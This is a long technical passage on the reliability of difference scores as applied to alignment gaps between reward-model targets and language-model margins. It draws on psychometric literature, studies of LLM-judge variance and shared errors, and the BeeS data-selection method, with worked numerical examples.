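Two scores cancel completely when they belong to the same text. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use this to save money when comparing versions of a model. If two versions give the same response to a prompt, the judge's score drops out of the difference, so nobody needs to pay for it. With sampling that made identical responses more common, this removed 56 percent of the required scores for one small model and 90 percent for another, beyond the savings from never scoring the same response twice.

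### Targets without measurement error

If the developer sets the same fixed target for every unit, the gap is exactly as reliable as the current estimate. Subtracting a score from a constant reverses the order of the units but changes neither the true variance nor the error variance. In this case s₁ is zero, so the general formula reduces to r₂, and the old objection to difference scores does not apply. Suppose a developer measures how often a model gives harmful answers in each of 50 categories of request, and the rates have a reliability of 0.85 across the categories. If the target is zero for every category, the gaps also have a reliability of 0.85.

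If the developer instead chooses a separate target for each category, say zero for weapons and 3 percent for medical questions, the targets contain no error (r₁ = 1) but they vary, and the gap can be more or less reliable than the measured rates. Suppose the targets and the measured rates have equal standard deviations and the rates have a reliability of 0.80. If targets and rates correlate at 0.3, the gap's reliability is 0.86. If they correlate at 0.7, because the model is already safer where the developer sets stricter targets, the gap's reliability is 0.67, even though the error in each gap is the same.

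### Doing the calculation

1. Fix the units and the exact form of the gap, including any rescaling, weights and absolute values. The formula applies to the two numbers that the developer actually subtracts.
2. Calculate both standard deviations and the correlation from the scores as collected.
3. Estimate each reliability by repeating the measurements on the same units, which the next section explains. If the two estimates share a judge, a prompt wording or some other condition, estimate the independent correlation as well.
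4. Divide the independent correlation by √(r₁r₂) to get the true correlation. A result clearly above 1 means that the inputs don't belong together or that the errors are linked after all.
5. Calculate the true variance with the independent correlation and the observed variance with the linked one, then divide.
6. Correlate the gap with each of its two parts, to check that it is not just repeating one of them.

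Suppose explicit margins have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.85, and implicit margins have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.70. The independent correlation is 0.20 and the linked correlation is 0.25. The true correlation is then 0.26, which is within the possible range. The true variance of the gap is 3.40 + 1.01 − 0.96 = 3.45, and the observed variance is 4 + 1.44 − 1.20 = 4.24, so the reliability is 0.81. The square root of the difference between these variances is the standard error of a single gap, about 0.9 points. The gap correlates at 0.83 with the explicit margin and −0.34 with the implicit margin, so it mostly reflects the reward model, with some influence from the language model.

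The absolute values in the first step matter because alignment potential subtracts the sizes of the margins. Deng and colleagues plotted correlations between signed margins, and the correlation between sizes may be different. The reliabilities also differ: if signed implicit margins are normally distributed around zero with a reliability of 0.80, their sizes have a reliability of only about 0.60.

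All the inputs must describe the same set of units, because reliability changes with the spread of the units. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) varied only that spread in a simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, and one common coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Combining a published reliability with a correlation from the developer's own data can therefore produce an impossible value. For example, with reliabilities of 0.70 from one dataset and a correlation of 0.75 from a more varied one, the short formula gives −0.20, but a reliability cannot be negative.

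Cronbach and Furby say that a researcher who uses a published reliability must adjust it for the variance of the new sample. One way is to assume that the error variance stays the same. A reliability of 0.90 in a dataset with a standard deviation of 2 implies an error variance of 0.4. In a dataset with a standard deviation of 1.2, the same error variance would give a reliability of 1 − 0.4/1.44, or 0.72.

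The reliability of group averages has to be calculated separately. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues analyzed questionnaires that 1,517 students filled in before and after a teaching program. The before-and-after differences were most reliable for individual students and least reliable for school districts. For districts, leaving the teacher or student level out of the calculation made the differences look more reliable than they were. So a reliability calculated across preference pairs doesn't apply to average gaps for whole topics.

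Developers who can measure everything twice don't need the formula. Cronbach and Furby define the reliability of a difference as its correlation with a second, independently observed difference. A developer can compute every gap with one reward model and prompt wording, compute them all again with a newly trained reward model and a new wording, and correlate the two sets. This also works for M1, where the formula fails because M1 takes the absolute value after subtracting.

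## Measuring the error in the target and the current estimate

To estimate the reliability of the target and the current estimate, a developer must measure the same units more than once and change something between measurements. Rerunning the same reward model produces the same margins, so 100 runs would suggest a reliability of 1 no matter how wrong the margins were. Using a second reward model can reveal errors that the first makes on every run.

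### What to repeat

For a replication study, the developer draws a few hundred pairs at random from the dataset they plan to rank, then scores each pair under several conditions. Each kind of repetition reveals only some of the errors. In the table, "base model" means the language model that developers turn into a reward model.

| What changes between measurements | Error it exposes | Error it leaves hidden |
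|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same reward model) | None | All of it |
| Reward model's training seed | Chance variation in training | Errors from the base model and training data |
| Reward model's base model or training data | Errors specific to one base model or dataset | Errors common to all the reward models |
| Judge's random sampling | Inconsistency within one judge | That judge's stable biases |
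| Order of the two responses | Preference for the first or second position | Biases unrelated to order |
| Wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to phrasing, in either half of the gap | Errors that do not depend on phrasing |
| Current model's sampled answer | Variation in the model's own behavior | Errors in the grading |

The last row matters only when a judge grades newly sampled answers from the current model. An implicit margin comes from the probabilities of stored responses, so it involves no sampling. Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to vary it.

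Researchers often run judges at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides a judge's uncertainty without removing it. For example, a judge with a 51 percent chance of choosing response A will choose A on every run at this setting.

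A judge can also be highly repeatable and obviously biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but the rates at which they chose the first response differed from 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. Rerunning the judges with the responses in the same order would not reveal this bias, but swapping the order does, and averaging over both orders cancels much of it.

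Rewording a prompt must not change the task. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats a paraphrase that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument. It isn't always clear whether a change goes that far. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) counts a plain prompt and a step-by-step reasoning prompt as two samples from the same population of prompts, whereas Messing warns that switching between them may change what the researcher is measuring. Some changes clearly have effects too large to average over. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that context effects shifted language models' annotations by 69 to 85 points, and considers these shifts far too large and systematic to be random noise.

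Retraining the current model with new seeds is only relevant if the developer is judging a training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every training stage with three seeds and measured how far the resulting models agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. This variation is not error in one finished model's gap score, because the other seeds produced different models.

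### Splitting the variance by source

Classical test theory puts all random error into one term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, divides it among sources such as judges, wordings and occasions. The researcher first estimates how much each source contributes, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

Suppose a developer calculates the explicit margins of 300 pairs four times, using two reward models and two wordings of each prompt. Reward models can use different scales, so the developer first rescales the margins to have the same spread under each. Each of the four sets of margins then has a variance of 3.4. The covariance between two sets depends on what they have in common:

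| What the two sets share | Covariance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward model nor wording | 2.0 | The pairs themselves |
| Wording only | 2.2 | The pairs, plus effects of wording |
| Reward model only | 2.8 | The pairs, plus quirks of the reward model |

Subtraction gives a true variance of 2.0, with 0.2 from wording and 0.8 from the reward model. The remaining 0.4 is error specific to one combination of reward model and wording. A single margin therefore has a reliability of 2.0/3.4, or 0.59. A developer who had used only one reward model and reworded the prompts would have calculated 2.8/3.4, or 0.82, because that reward model's quirks would have looked like true differences between pairs.

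With m reward models and w wordings, the error variance of the average margin is 0.8/m + 0.2/w + 0.4/(mw). This lets the developer compare ways of spending the same effort:

| Reward models | Wordings | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With one reward model, even an unlimited number of rewordings would raise the reliability only to 0.71. 0.82 would be the right figure if the developer cared only about distance from that reward model's preferences, but developers usually use the reward model as a stand-in for what people want.

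The developer does the same for the implicit margins, using the same wordings. The developer can then also calculate the two correlations between explicit and implicit margins that the reliability formula needs. The linked correlation uses margins measured under the same wording, and the independent correlation uses margins measured under different wordings.

In Kishore's larger example, which uses simulated data, three language models grade 120 written requests using four prompts and five runs each. Agreement between runs of the same model and prompt was about 0.93. When differences between models and prompts also counted as error, the reliability of one rating was 0.74. Using five runs raised it only to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

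Variance estimates can be very uncertain when a study includes only a few models. Kishore estimated the variance in overall severity between the three models at 0.077, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Differences in severity don't affect the ranking of pairs, but they affect a gap that a developer reports in points.

### How much reward models and judges vary

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores varied between ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. On four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from about 3 to 14. The median variance was above 3.8 in every dataset, which is a standard deviation of more than 1.9 points. Some of this variation could cancel when a developer subtracts one response's score from another's,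 but these differences also varied substantially between models.

To save computing power, Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete model, froze it, and trained ten separate final layers on top, each with only 2,048 weights. An error in the frozen part affects all ten, so full retraining would probably produce more variation than they found. The variances also measure the size of the error but not the reliability of the scores.

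*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges, repeating each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that comparison. The response order changed at random between runs, so these reversals include position effects. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so verdicts on more unequal pairs should be steadier.

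Messing split the variance of real safety ratings from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are harmful. Three judges rated 141 responses, using five prompt wordings and eight reruns. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating. Disagreements about particular responses added 16.7 percent, and differences in how the prompt wording affected each judge's ratings added 12.4 percent. Reruns contributed less than 0.5 percent.

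These percentages apply to an average over many responses, where random differences between reruns mostly cancel out. Messing notes that rerun variation is large for individual items. A developer can therefore often ignore it when reporting an average gap, but not when ranking preference pairs by a judge's scores.

Averaging over judges and wordings also made the scores more accurate. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, a single judge's ratings agreed with the human vote 67.0 percent of the time, while an average over three judges and five wordings agreed 72.5 percent. When the judges picked a winner directly instead of rating each answer, averaging improved agreement less, from 68.3 to 69.6 percent.

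### What a weak correlation between the margins means

Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins ranging from high to strongly negative. They present the relationship in scatter plots rather than as a coefficient, so developers need to calculate the correlation on their own data. When difference scores are unreliable, the usual cause is a strong correlation between their two components. A weak correlation removes that cause, but it may also mean that the two margins measure different things.

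Random error in the implicit margins is probably not the main explanation. The margins from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models correlated strongly, which could not happen if both were mostly noise. But if both models learned from the same small sample of pairs, they could share errors from that sample.

Another possibility is that the language model had not learned much yet. Its implicit margins came from training on only 2,000 pairs, and a model far from its target should have margins unlike the target's. A gap score is supposed to detect this difference. A developer can test this explanation by training the model further on the reward model's labels. If the implicit and explicit margins measure the same thing, the implicit margins on held-out pairs should move toward the explicit ones. If they don't, the gap score compares different quantities and has a validity problem, however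 reliable it is.

The target may also depend on the choice of reward model. Deng and colleagues used one strong reward model to score several responses to each prompt and pick the pair with the widest margin. They then scored those pairs with a second reward model that performed about as well on a standard benchmark, and many of the pairs were ambiguous by its scores. Regression toward the mean would explain some of this discrepancy, but a developer who used only the first model would not see it.

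Their remedy, BeeS, converts each margin into a probability that the preference label is correct. A margin of −2 or less becomes 0, a margin at or above an upper limit becomes 1, and values in between lie on a straight line. The method then combines two probabilities p and q as

combined probability = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If the upper limit is 6, a margin of 4 becomes a probability of 0.75 and a margin of 0 becomes 0.25. Two margins of 4 give a combined probability of 0.90, but a 4 and a 0 give only 0.50. If one margin is −2, the combined probability is 0 unless the other margin has reached the upper limit. BeeS therefore favors pairs for which the margin from every source is clearly positive.

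The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent given the correct label. If the second margin duplicates the first, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.75, but the formula still raises it to 0.90. Implicit margins from two sizes of the same language model may be close to duplicates.

Deng and colleagues tested BeeS by selecting 2,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained 3-billion-parameter model won, as judged by GPT-4.

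| Selection rule | Summarization (TL;DR) | Helpful and harmless dialogue (HH) | General chat (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The gain on summarization is far larger than chance variation over 400 test prompts would explain. On the other two datasets, BeeS roughly matched the better single margin. In four larger tests with 8-billion-parameter models, it beat the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which margin will work. But BeeS ranks a pair highest when both margins are large, even if the model has little left to learn from that pair, so it does not measure a gap.

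### Errors that every measurement repeats

In the worked example, the 2.0 of "true" variance is whatever the two reward models agree on, including any mistakes they share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes among judges by comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. They used five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, for ten judges in all, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. The effective number of independent judges is

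n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

which here is about 3.5. With the same average correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 4.9.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right response 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed also shared errors, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing the three leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right slightly less often than a vote of the leading three alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

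*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, and voting cannot correct such errors. If the judges' errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one of the roughly one thousand test items.

Reward models can inherit this kind of bias from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma, and trained others on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models tended to favor words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", more than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave more weight to words about relationships, such as "love". Averaging over more training seeds of a Llama-based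 reward model would leave this bias unchanged.

The language models' own probabilities showed the same difference, which is a particular problem for gap scores. Suppose people value two answers equally, but a Llama language model and a Llama-based reward model both score one of them 1 point higher. The measured gap is 1 − 1 = 0, although the language model is a point away from what people want. The language model's 1-point difference is part of the real gap, so it should not cancel. Christian and colleagues tested only single words, and the effect on longer responses may differ. A developer can check for it by including a reward model with a different base.

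Detecting a bias that all the available models share requires outside evidence. Kishore built one into the simulated ratings by making the language models, but not the human raters, reward longer answers. The average model rating still correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating and passed the usual tests of agreement. The bias became visible only when Kishore checked whether the difference between model and human ratings varied with answer length. Each standard deviation of length, about 10 words, added 0.23 points to the model's rating relative to the human one. Real judges may not have this bias, since Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges under one grading prompt.

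Human ratings contain error too, so a single disagreement with a person doesn't show that a reward model is biased. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independently trained reward model agreed with about 75 percent of UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, while human agreement was only 59 to 68 percent. Disagreement that varies with length, topic or some other feature is better evidence of bias than the overall rate.

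The current estimate can have the same fault. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but less stable when they reversed the answer options. The scores did not match how the models behaved when writing reference letters, recommending neighborhoods or giving advice. For sexism and racism, the correlation between scores and behavior was negative. A developer who used these scores as the current estimate could conclude that the most biased models had the smallest gaps.

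## Deciding whether the classic objection to difference scores applies

Whether the classic objection applies depends on what the gap is used for. A gap with a reliability of 0.3 doesn't identify well which preference pairs a model has yet to learn, but the same measurements might still be good enough to estimate the model's average improvement to within a point. Psychologists argued about difference scores for decades partly because they had different uses in mind.

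### How measurement error gets into a gain

In *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), the psychometrician Frederic Lord used people's weights to discuss the regression effect, in which units with extreme first scores tend to have less extreme second scores even if nothing about them has changed. Cronbach and Furby built on Lord's work and held that raw gains lead to false conclusions mainly because the gains are systematically related to random error. The first score is subtracted to get the gain, so a first score that is 2 points too low by chance makes the gain 2 points too high.

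Suppose a developer scores a model twice on a large set of test items without training it in between, so the true gain on every item is zero. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80. Items that first scored 10 points below the mean will average only 8 points below it the second time, which looks like a gain of 2 points, and items that started 10 points above the mean will seem to lose 2. Across all the items, the first score and the apparent gain have a correlation of −0.32, entirely because of measurement error.

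An alignment gap works the same way, because the current estimate is also subtracted. If the language model's margin on a preference pair is too low by chance, the model seems to have more left to learn from that pair than it does.

### Four uses for a difference score

Cronbach and Furby blamed much of the confusion about difference scores on researchers who didn't say what they wanted the scores for. They found four uses in the literature and judged each one separately. Each use has a close counterpart in work on AI models.

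| Use of the difference | Example from psychology | Cronbach and Furby's verdict | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of an experiment | Does a teaching method work? | Unnecessary, because final scores are enough | Comparing average progress |
| Rate of growth to explain | What kinds of people learn fastest? | Nothing gained over relating final scores to true initial scores | Finding what predicts improvement |
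| Way to pick out individuals | Which pupils are underachieving? | Hard to defend for raw differences; better to compare each final score with a prediction | Choosing individual training examples |
| Measure of a concept | How far do people fall short of their ideal selves? | Doubtful; usually better to analyze the two scores separately | Treating the gap as a quantity in its own right |

They recommended gain scores of any kind only for picking out individuals, and even there they rejected plain subtraction. They meant these verdicts to cover all differences between two variables, not just changes over time. The verdicts therefore apply to a gap between a reward model's margin and a language model's margin, as well as to a change in one model's score.

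### When every item improves by the same amount

One reply to the objection is that difference scores can have low reliability even when the measurement is good. If every unit's true change is the same, the true changes have no variance, so the difference scores have zero reliability however small the measurement errors are.

David Rogosa and John Willett published a short defense of the difference score in 1983. In the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett describes it as using an algebraic argument and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Rogosa later compiled a list of myths about longitudinal research, including the beliefs that the difference score is "intrinsically unreliable and unfair" and that residual change, a popular replacement, cures its faults.

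Overall and Woodward (1975) argued in *Unreliability of difference scores* that a significance test on difference scores has the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real change, when the reliability of those scores is zero.

For example, a developer might score a model on 400 test items before and after training that raises the true score on every item by exactly 5 points. Random error gives the observed changes a standard deviation of 10 points. Because all of this variation is error, the changes have zero reliability, and the item that seems to have improved most only had the luckiest errors. But the errors mostly cancel in the average, which has a standard error of 10/√400, or 0.5 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the average improvement is between 4 and 6 points.

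The table compares this case with one where the true changes still average 5 points but have a variance of 100 across items. It also shows what happens if the developer halves the error variance.

| Variance of true changes | Error variance of changes | Reliability of changes | Standard error of average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
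| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

When the true changes vary, reliability goes up but the average becomes less certain, because another sample of items might have improved by more or less. This extra uncertainty matters only if the 400 items are meant to represent a larger population. If the developer cares only about these items, the standard error stays at 0.50 in the third row and 0.35 in the fourth.

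Humphreys and Drasgow opposed the idea that the reliability of a difference is unimportant. Their most serious objection, in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), is that the statistical model behind this idea rarely suits psychological data. It probably rarely suits language models either, since a model that already answers an item perfectly can't improve on it. They added in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* that a powerful test on a difference score requires reliable measurement of the outcome. The table supports them in that reducing error always makes the average more precise. But it also shows that an average can be precise when the reliability of the changes is moderate or zero, so the argument they opposed doesn't need every item to change equally.

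Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains why the two sides could both be right. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while the power of a test on an average depends on their sum. The ratio doesn't determine the sum, since two numbers with a ratio of 2 can add up to 3 or 6. Krajcsi notes that statisticians had worked this out by the end of the 1970s. Earlier results seemed to conflict because they held different quantities fixed.

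### Whether the fault lies in subtraction

In 1996 the journal *Applied Psychological Measurement* published Williams and Zimmerman's defense of gain scores, with two commentaries. They pointed out that few people had estimated the reliability of gains from data. Most of the case against gain scores came from putting somewhat arbitrary values, such as equal standard deviations, into textbook formulas.

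They argued that successful teaching often changes the spread of scores. Beginners may bunch near the bottom of a scale and then spread out as they learn, or a test may be so easy after the teaching that people bunch at the top. They also warned against converting both sets of scores to standard scores, because this forces the two spreads to be equal and can make the difference look less reliable than in its original units.

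Huang and colleagues make this conversion when they calculate alignment potential. A reliability calculated from their rescaled margins may not hold for the gap in its original units. A developer who sets the weight α to 1 has chosen the equal spreads that the textbook formula assumes.

Williams and Zimmerman argued that a score is "not unreliable just because that function is a difference". They did not claim that difference scores are usually reliable, and they thought many were not. Determining whether a particular gap is reliable requires the kind of replication study described in the previous section.

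Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, went further and questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change. Williams and Zimmerman replied in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, agreeing that a very precise measure of change can have a reliability of zero. As a correction, they pointed out that when everyone changes equally, reliability is zero if there is any error, however small, but undefined (zero divided by zero) if there is none.

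They then showed that the same thing happens without any subtraction. If six people all have a true score of 100 on a single test, and the errors are about a ten-billionth of a point, the test is extraordinarily precise, but its reliability is zero because their true scores don't differ. In the other commentary, Lloyd Humphreys still doubted that gain scores are reliable. Williams and Zimmerman observed that he and many other critics nevertheless accepted reliability as a meaningful property of a single test.

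### The reliability paradox

Psychologists later found the same pattern in some of their best-known experiments. In the Stroop task, people are slower to identify the ink color of a word when the word names a different color. In the flanker task, they are slower to report which way an arrow points when the arrows around it point the other way. Psychologists measure both effects by subtracting the average response time on matching trials from the average on conflicting trials.

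*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) tested seven such tasks on students in two sessions three weeks apart. Two studies, which began with 50 and 62 students, included the Stroop and flanker tasks, with 240 trials of each type per session. The table gives the test-retest reliability from both studies, followed by the standard errors of measurement in milliseconds.

| Response time | Reliability, first study | Reliability, second study | Standard error, first study | Standard error, second study |
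|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, matching | 0.74 | 0.69 | 24 | 20 |
| Flanker, conflicting | 0.66 | 0.62 | 32 | 28 |
| Flanker, difference | 0.40 | 0.57 | 15 | 15 |
| Stroop, matching | 0.77 | 0.72 | 33 | 31 |
| Stroop, conflicting | 0.67 | 0.70 | 42 | 33 |
| Stroop, difference | 0.60 | 0.66 | 21 | 24 |

Every difference is less reliable than the two times it comes from, but it also has a smaller standard error. If the errors in the two flanker times in the first study had been independent, the standard error of their difference would have been 40 milliseconds. It was 15, so most of the error must have been common to both times, as when someone is slow all day, and subtraction removed it. Reliability still fell because subtraction also removed most of the true variation between people. Hedge and colleagues found that the total variance of a difference was often only a third or a quarter of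 the variance of its components.

They argue that the tasks became popular for the same reason they are unreliable in this sense. An effect is easiest to reproduce when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves little variation by which to rank people. In a large project run by many laboratories, every attempt to reproduce the Stroop effect succeeded. An alignment benchmark could have the same weakness. If researchers favor a benchmark because almost every training method improves scores on it by a similar amount, it will show that training works but be poor at showing which method works best.

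Not all of the differences were unreliable. When Hedge and colleagues counted errors on the flanker task instead of timing responses, the difference in the second study had a reliability of 0.72, higher than either of its components (0.37 and 0.58). People rarely make mistakes on matching trials, so the baseline being subtracted varied little. Similarly, if the target is nearly the same for every item, one of the two scores in the gap varies little.

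Krajcsi cautions that nobody yet knows whether effects that are easy to reproduce tend to be unreliable. The studies that reported the paradox mostly used tasks scored by subtraction, and these tasks may not represent psychological effects as a whole.

### Differences between groups

Hedge and colleagues accepted that an unreliable task could still detect a difference between two groups if the difference was large enough. Several later papers made the broader claim that poor reliability is not a problem for comparing groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that this claim is wrong because it confuses a change within one group with a difference between two groups.

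Their correction matters to a developer who wants to know, for example, whether a model's gaps are larger on medical prompts than on legal ones. Researchers often report such a difference in standard deviations, and random error increases the standard deviation. If the group labels contain no error and reliability is the same in both groups,

observed standardized difference = true standardized difference × √reliability

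With a reliability of 0.40, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations looks like 0.32. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about 157 prompts in each group instead of 63.

Krajcsi, by contrast, says that reliability has no direct effect on comparisons of averages. The two papers differ mainly in that Krajcsi considers a fixed difference in points, while Karvelis and Diaconescu consider a fixed difference in true standard deviations. Random error does not bias the difference in points, so developers can avoid the shrinkage by reporting points with a standard error. They will still need more prompts if the scores are noisy.

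The loss is greater if the developer forms the groups by splitting a noisy score, such as when comparing the half of the prompts with the largest gaps against the rest, because some prompts end up in the wrong half. The observed difference is then approximately the true difference multiplied by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the score that defines the groups and one for the outcome. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed difference is about 63 percent of the true one. Karvelis and Diaconescu advise keeping the continuous score and calculating a correlation, which also needs a smaller sample.

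### Comparing average progress

The reliability objection mostly fails for average progress. Cronbach and Furby themselves say that when a study follows a single group, the best available estimate of the average true change is the group's average score after minus its average score before. They see no need to estimate each individual's gain first, since averaging those estimates gives the same answer.

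Their claim that final scores are enough is even stronger for AI models than for people. Two groups of students almost always differ a little at the start, but a developer can train two versions of a model from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Both versions then have the same initial score, so subtracting it from their final scores doesn't affect the comparison.

Comparing gains by models with different starting points is harder. If one laboratory's model improves by 8 points and another's by 5, the difference might reflect the training method, the original models or how much room each had to improve. More reliable gap scores would not separate these explanations. Cronbach and Furby quote Lord's warning that no statistical procedure can be relied on to adjust for existing differences between groups.

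Lord's regression effect can also bias an average if the developer chooses the items by their first scores. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and the developer keeps the roughly 100 prompts on which it failed in a single run. The same model will fail on only about 10 of those prompts in a second run, so a newer model that is no safer would seem to have fixed 90 percent of the failures. The developer can avoid this by running the old model again on the selected prompts and using only the new results as the baseline.

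### Finding what predicts improvement

A developer may want to know what kinds of prompts improve most with training, or what features of a model make it easier to align. Low reliability is a problem for these questions because it weakens every observed correlation with the gain. If the gains have a reliability of 0.4 and the predictor has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. If nearly all the prompts improved equally, there is little variation to explain, even with more precise measurement.

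The initial score causes a separate problem. Lord advised researchers looking for causes of weight gain to hold initial weight constant, so that they don't pick out variables that are merely related to initial weight. For AI models, this danger is greatest when the predictor comes from the same measurement as the initial score. For example, if a developer uses a language model's initial margins both to calculate the gains and to predict them, chance errors will make low margins look like a cause of improvement.

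Even perfectly measured gains can mislead a developer who looks at only one stage of training. Cronbach and Furby discuss experiments on learning a physical skill, in which mental ability was closely related to performance at first but much less so later. They infer that ability was negatively related to gains in the later stage, not that it was unimportant there, and suggest that brighter people had already worked out the task while others were still catching up. Similarly, a language model might first learn the topics with the most training examples. Those topics would then show the smallest gains in the second half of training, and a developer who measured only that half could wrongly conclude that extra examples are useless.

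More measurements can help with both problems. One of Willett's papers, listed by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, shows that adding one or two measurements to a before-and-after design can make estimates of individual change much more reliable, depending on their spacing. Suppose the true rates of improvement per training period have a variance of 1, and the errors in each score also have a variance of 1. Two measurements one period apart estimate the rates with a reliability of 0.33. If improvement is steady, adding a third measurement one period later and fitting a straight line raises the reliability to 0.67. Adding the third measurement halfway through the first period instead would leave it at 0.33, because the slope of a straight line fitted to three evenly spaced points doesn't depend on the middle score.

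### Choosing individual training examples

The objection is strongest when a developer ranks individual preference pairs by their gaps. Ranking requires true differences between the pairs, so a precise average gap doesn't help. Subtraction also makes the gap too large for pairs whose current margins are too low by chance, just as Cronbach and Furby found that raw gains give a spurious advantage to people with low initial scores. They add that an unexpectedly large gain is very hard to distinguish from luck, even after adjusting for the initial score.

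But Cronbach and Furby had in mind decisions about people, such as which pupils should receive clinical attention, where each wrong decision affects someone. A developer who selects 24,000 preference pairs needs the selected pairs to be better on average, and can tolerate many poor choices. If the selected pairs have observed gaps averaging 2 points above the dataset's average and the reliability is 0.5, their true gaps should average about 1 point above it. Low reliability therefore reduces the benefit of selection without necessarily removing it. This assumes the gap is a valid guide to what the model should learn. If the largest gaps mostly come from wrong labels, selecting them can be worse than choosing at random.

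### Treating the gap as a quantity in its own right

Some psychologists define self-satisfaction as the difference between people's ratings of themselves and of their ideal selves. An alignment gap is constructed in nearly the same way, from a current state and a target. Cronbach and Furby objected that there is little reason to assume the two ratings should have equal weight. Subtracting half of one rating from the other might give a better measure, but a researcher who considers only plain subtraction can't find out whether it does.

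This objection is about validity, and it applies even when both ratings are perfectly reliable. It does not apply when the target is fixed at the same value for every unit. If the target is zero harmful answers, for example, the gap is the current rate of harmful answers, and there are no weights to choose.

The theory behind direct preference optimization gives a gap between two margins the kind of justification that Cronbach and Furby found missing. Alignment potential departs from that theory, so its success at selecting training data doesn't show that a score of 2 means twice as much remaining misalignment as a score of 1.

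A numerical example from Williams and Zimmerman shows why a developer should test whether the gap predicts better than its parts. To show that a difference can be a good predictor, they describe one that correlates at 0.65 with an outside criterion. But the final score alone correlates at 0.70, so subtracting the initial score made the prediction slightly worse. Similarly, if the current estimate alone predicts harmful behavior better than the alignment gap does, subtracting that estimate from a target has not improved the prediction.

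Developers can also check whether gap scores that are supposed to measure the same thing correlate with each other. Psychologists often treat the Stroop and flanker differences as measures of a single ability to control responses. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two time differences, and only 0.25 after correcting for unreliability. If two alignment gaps correlated this weakly after the same correction, random error would not explain the weak correlation, and a developer would have no grounds for treating either gap as a measure of how far a model still is from its target.

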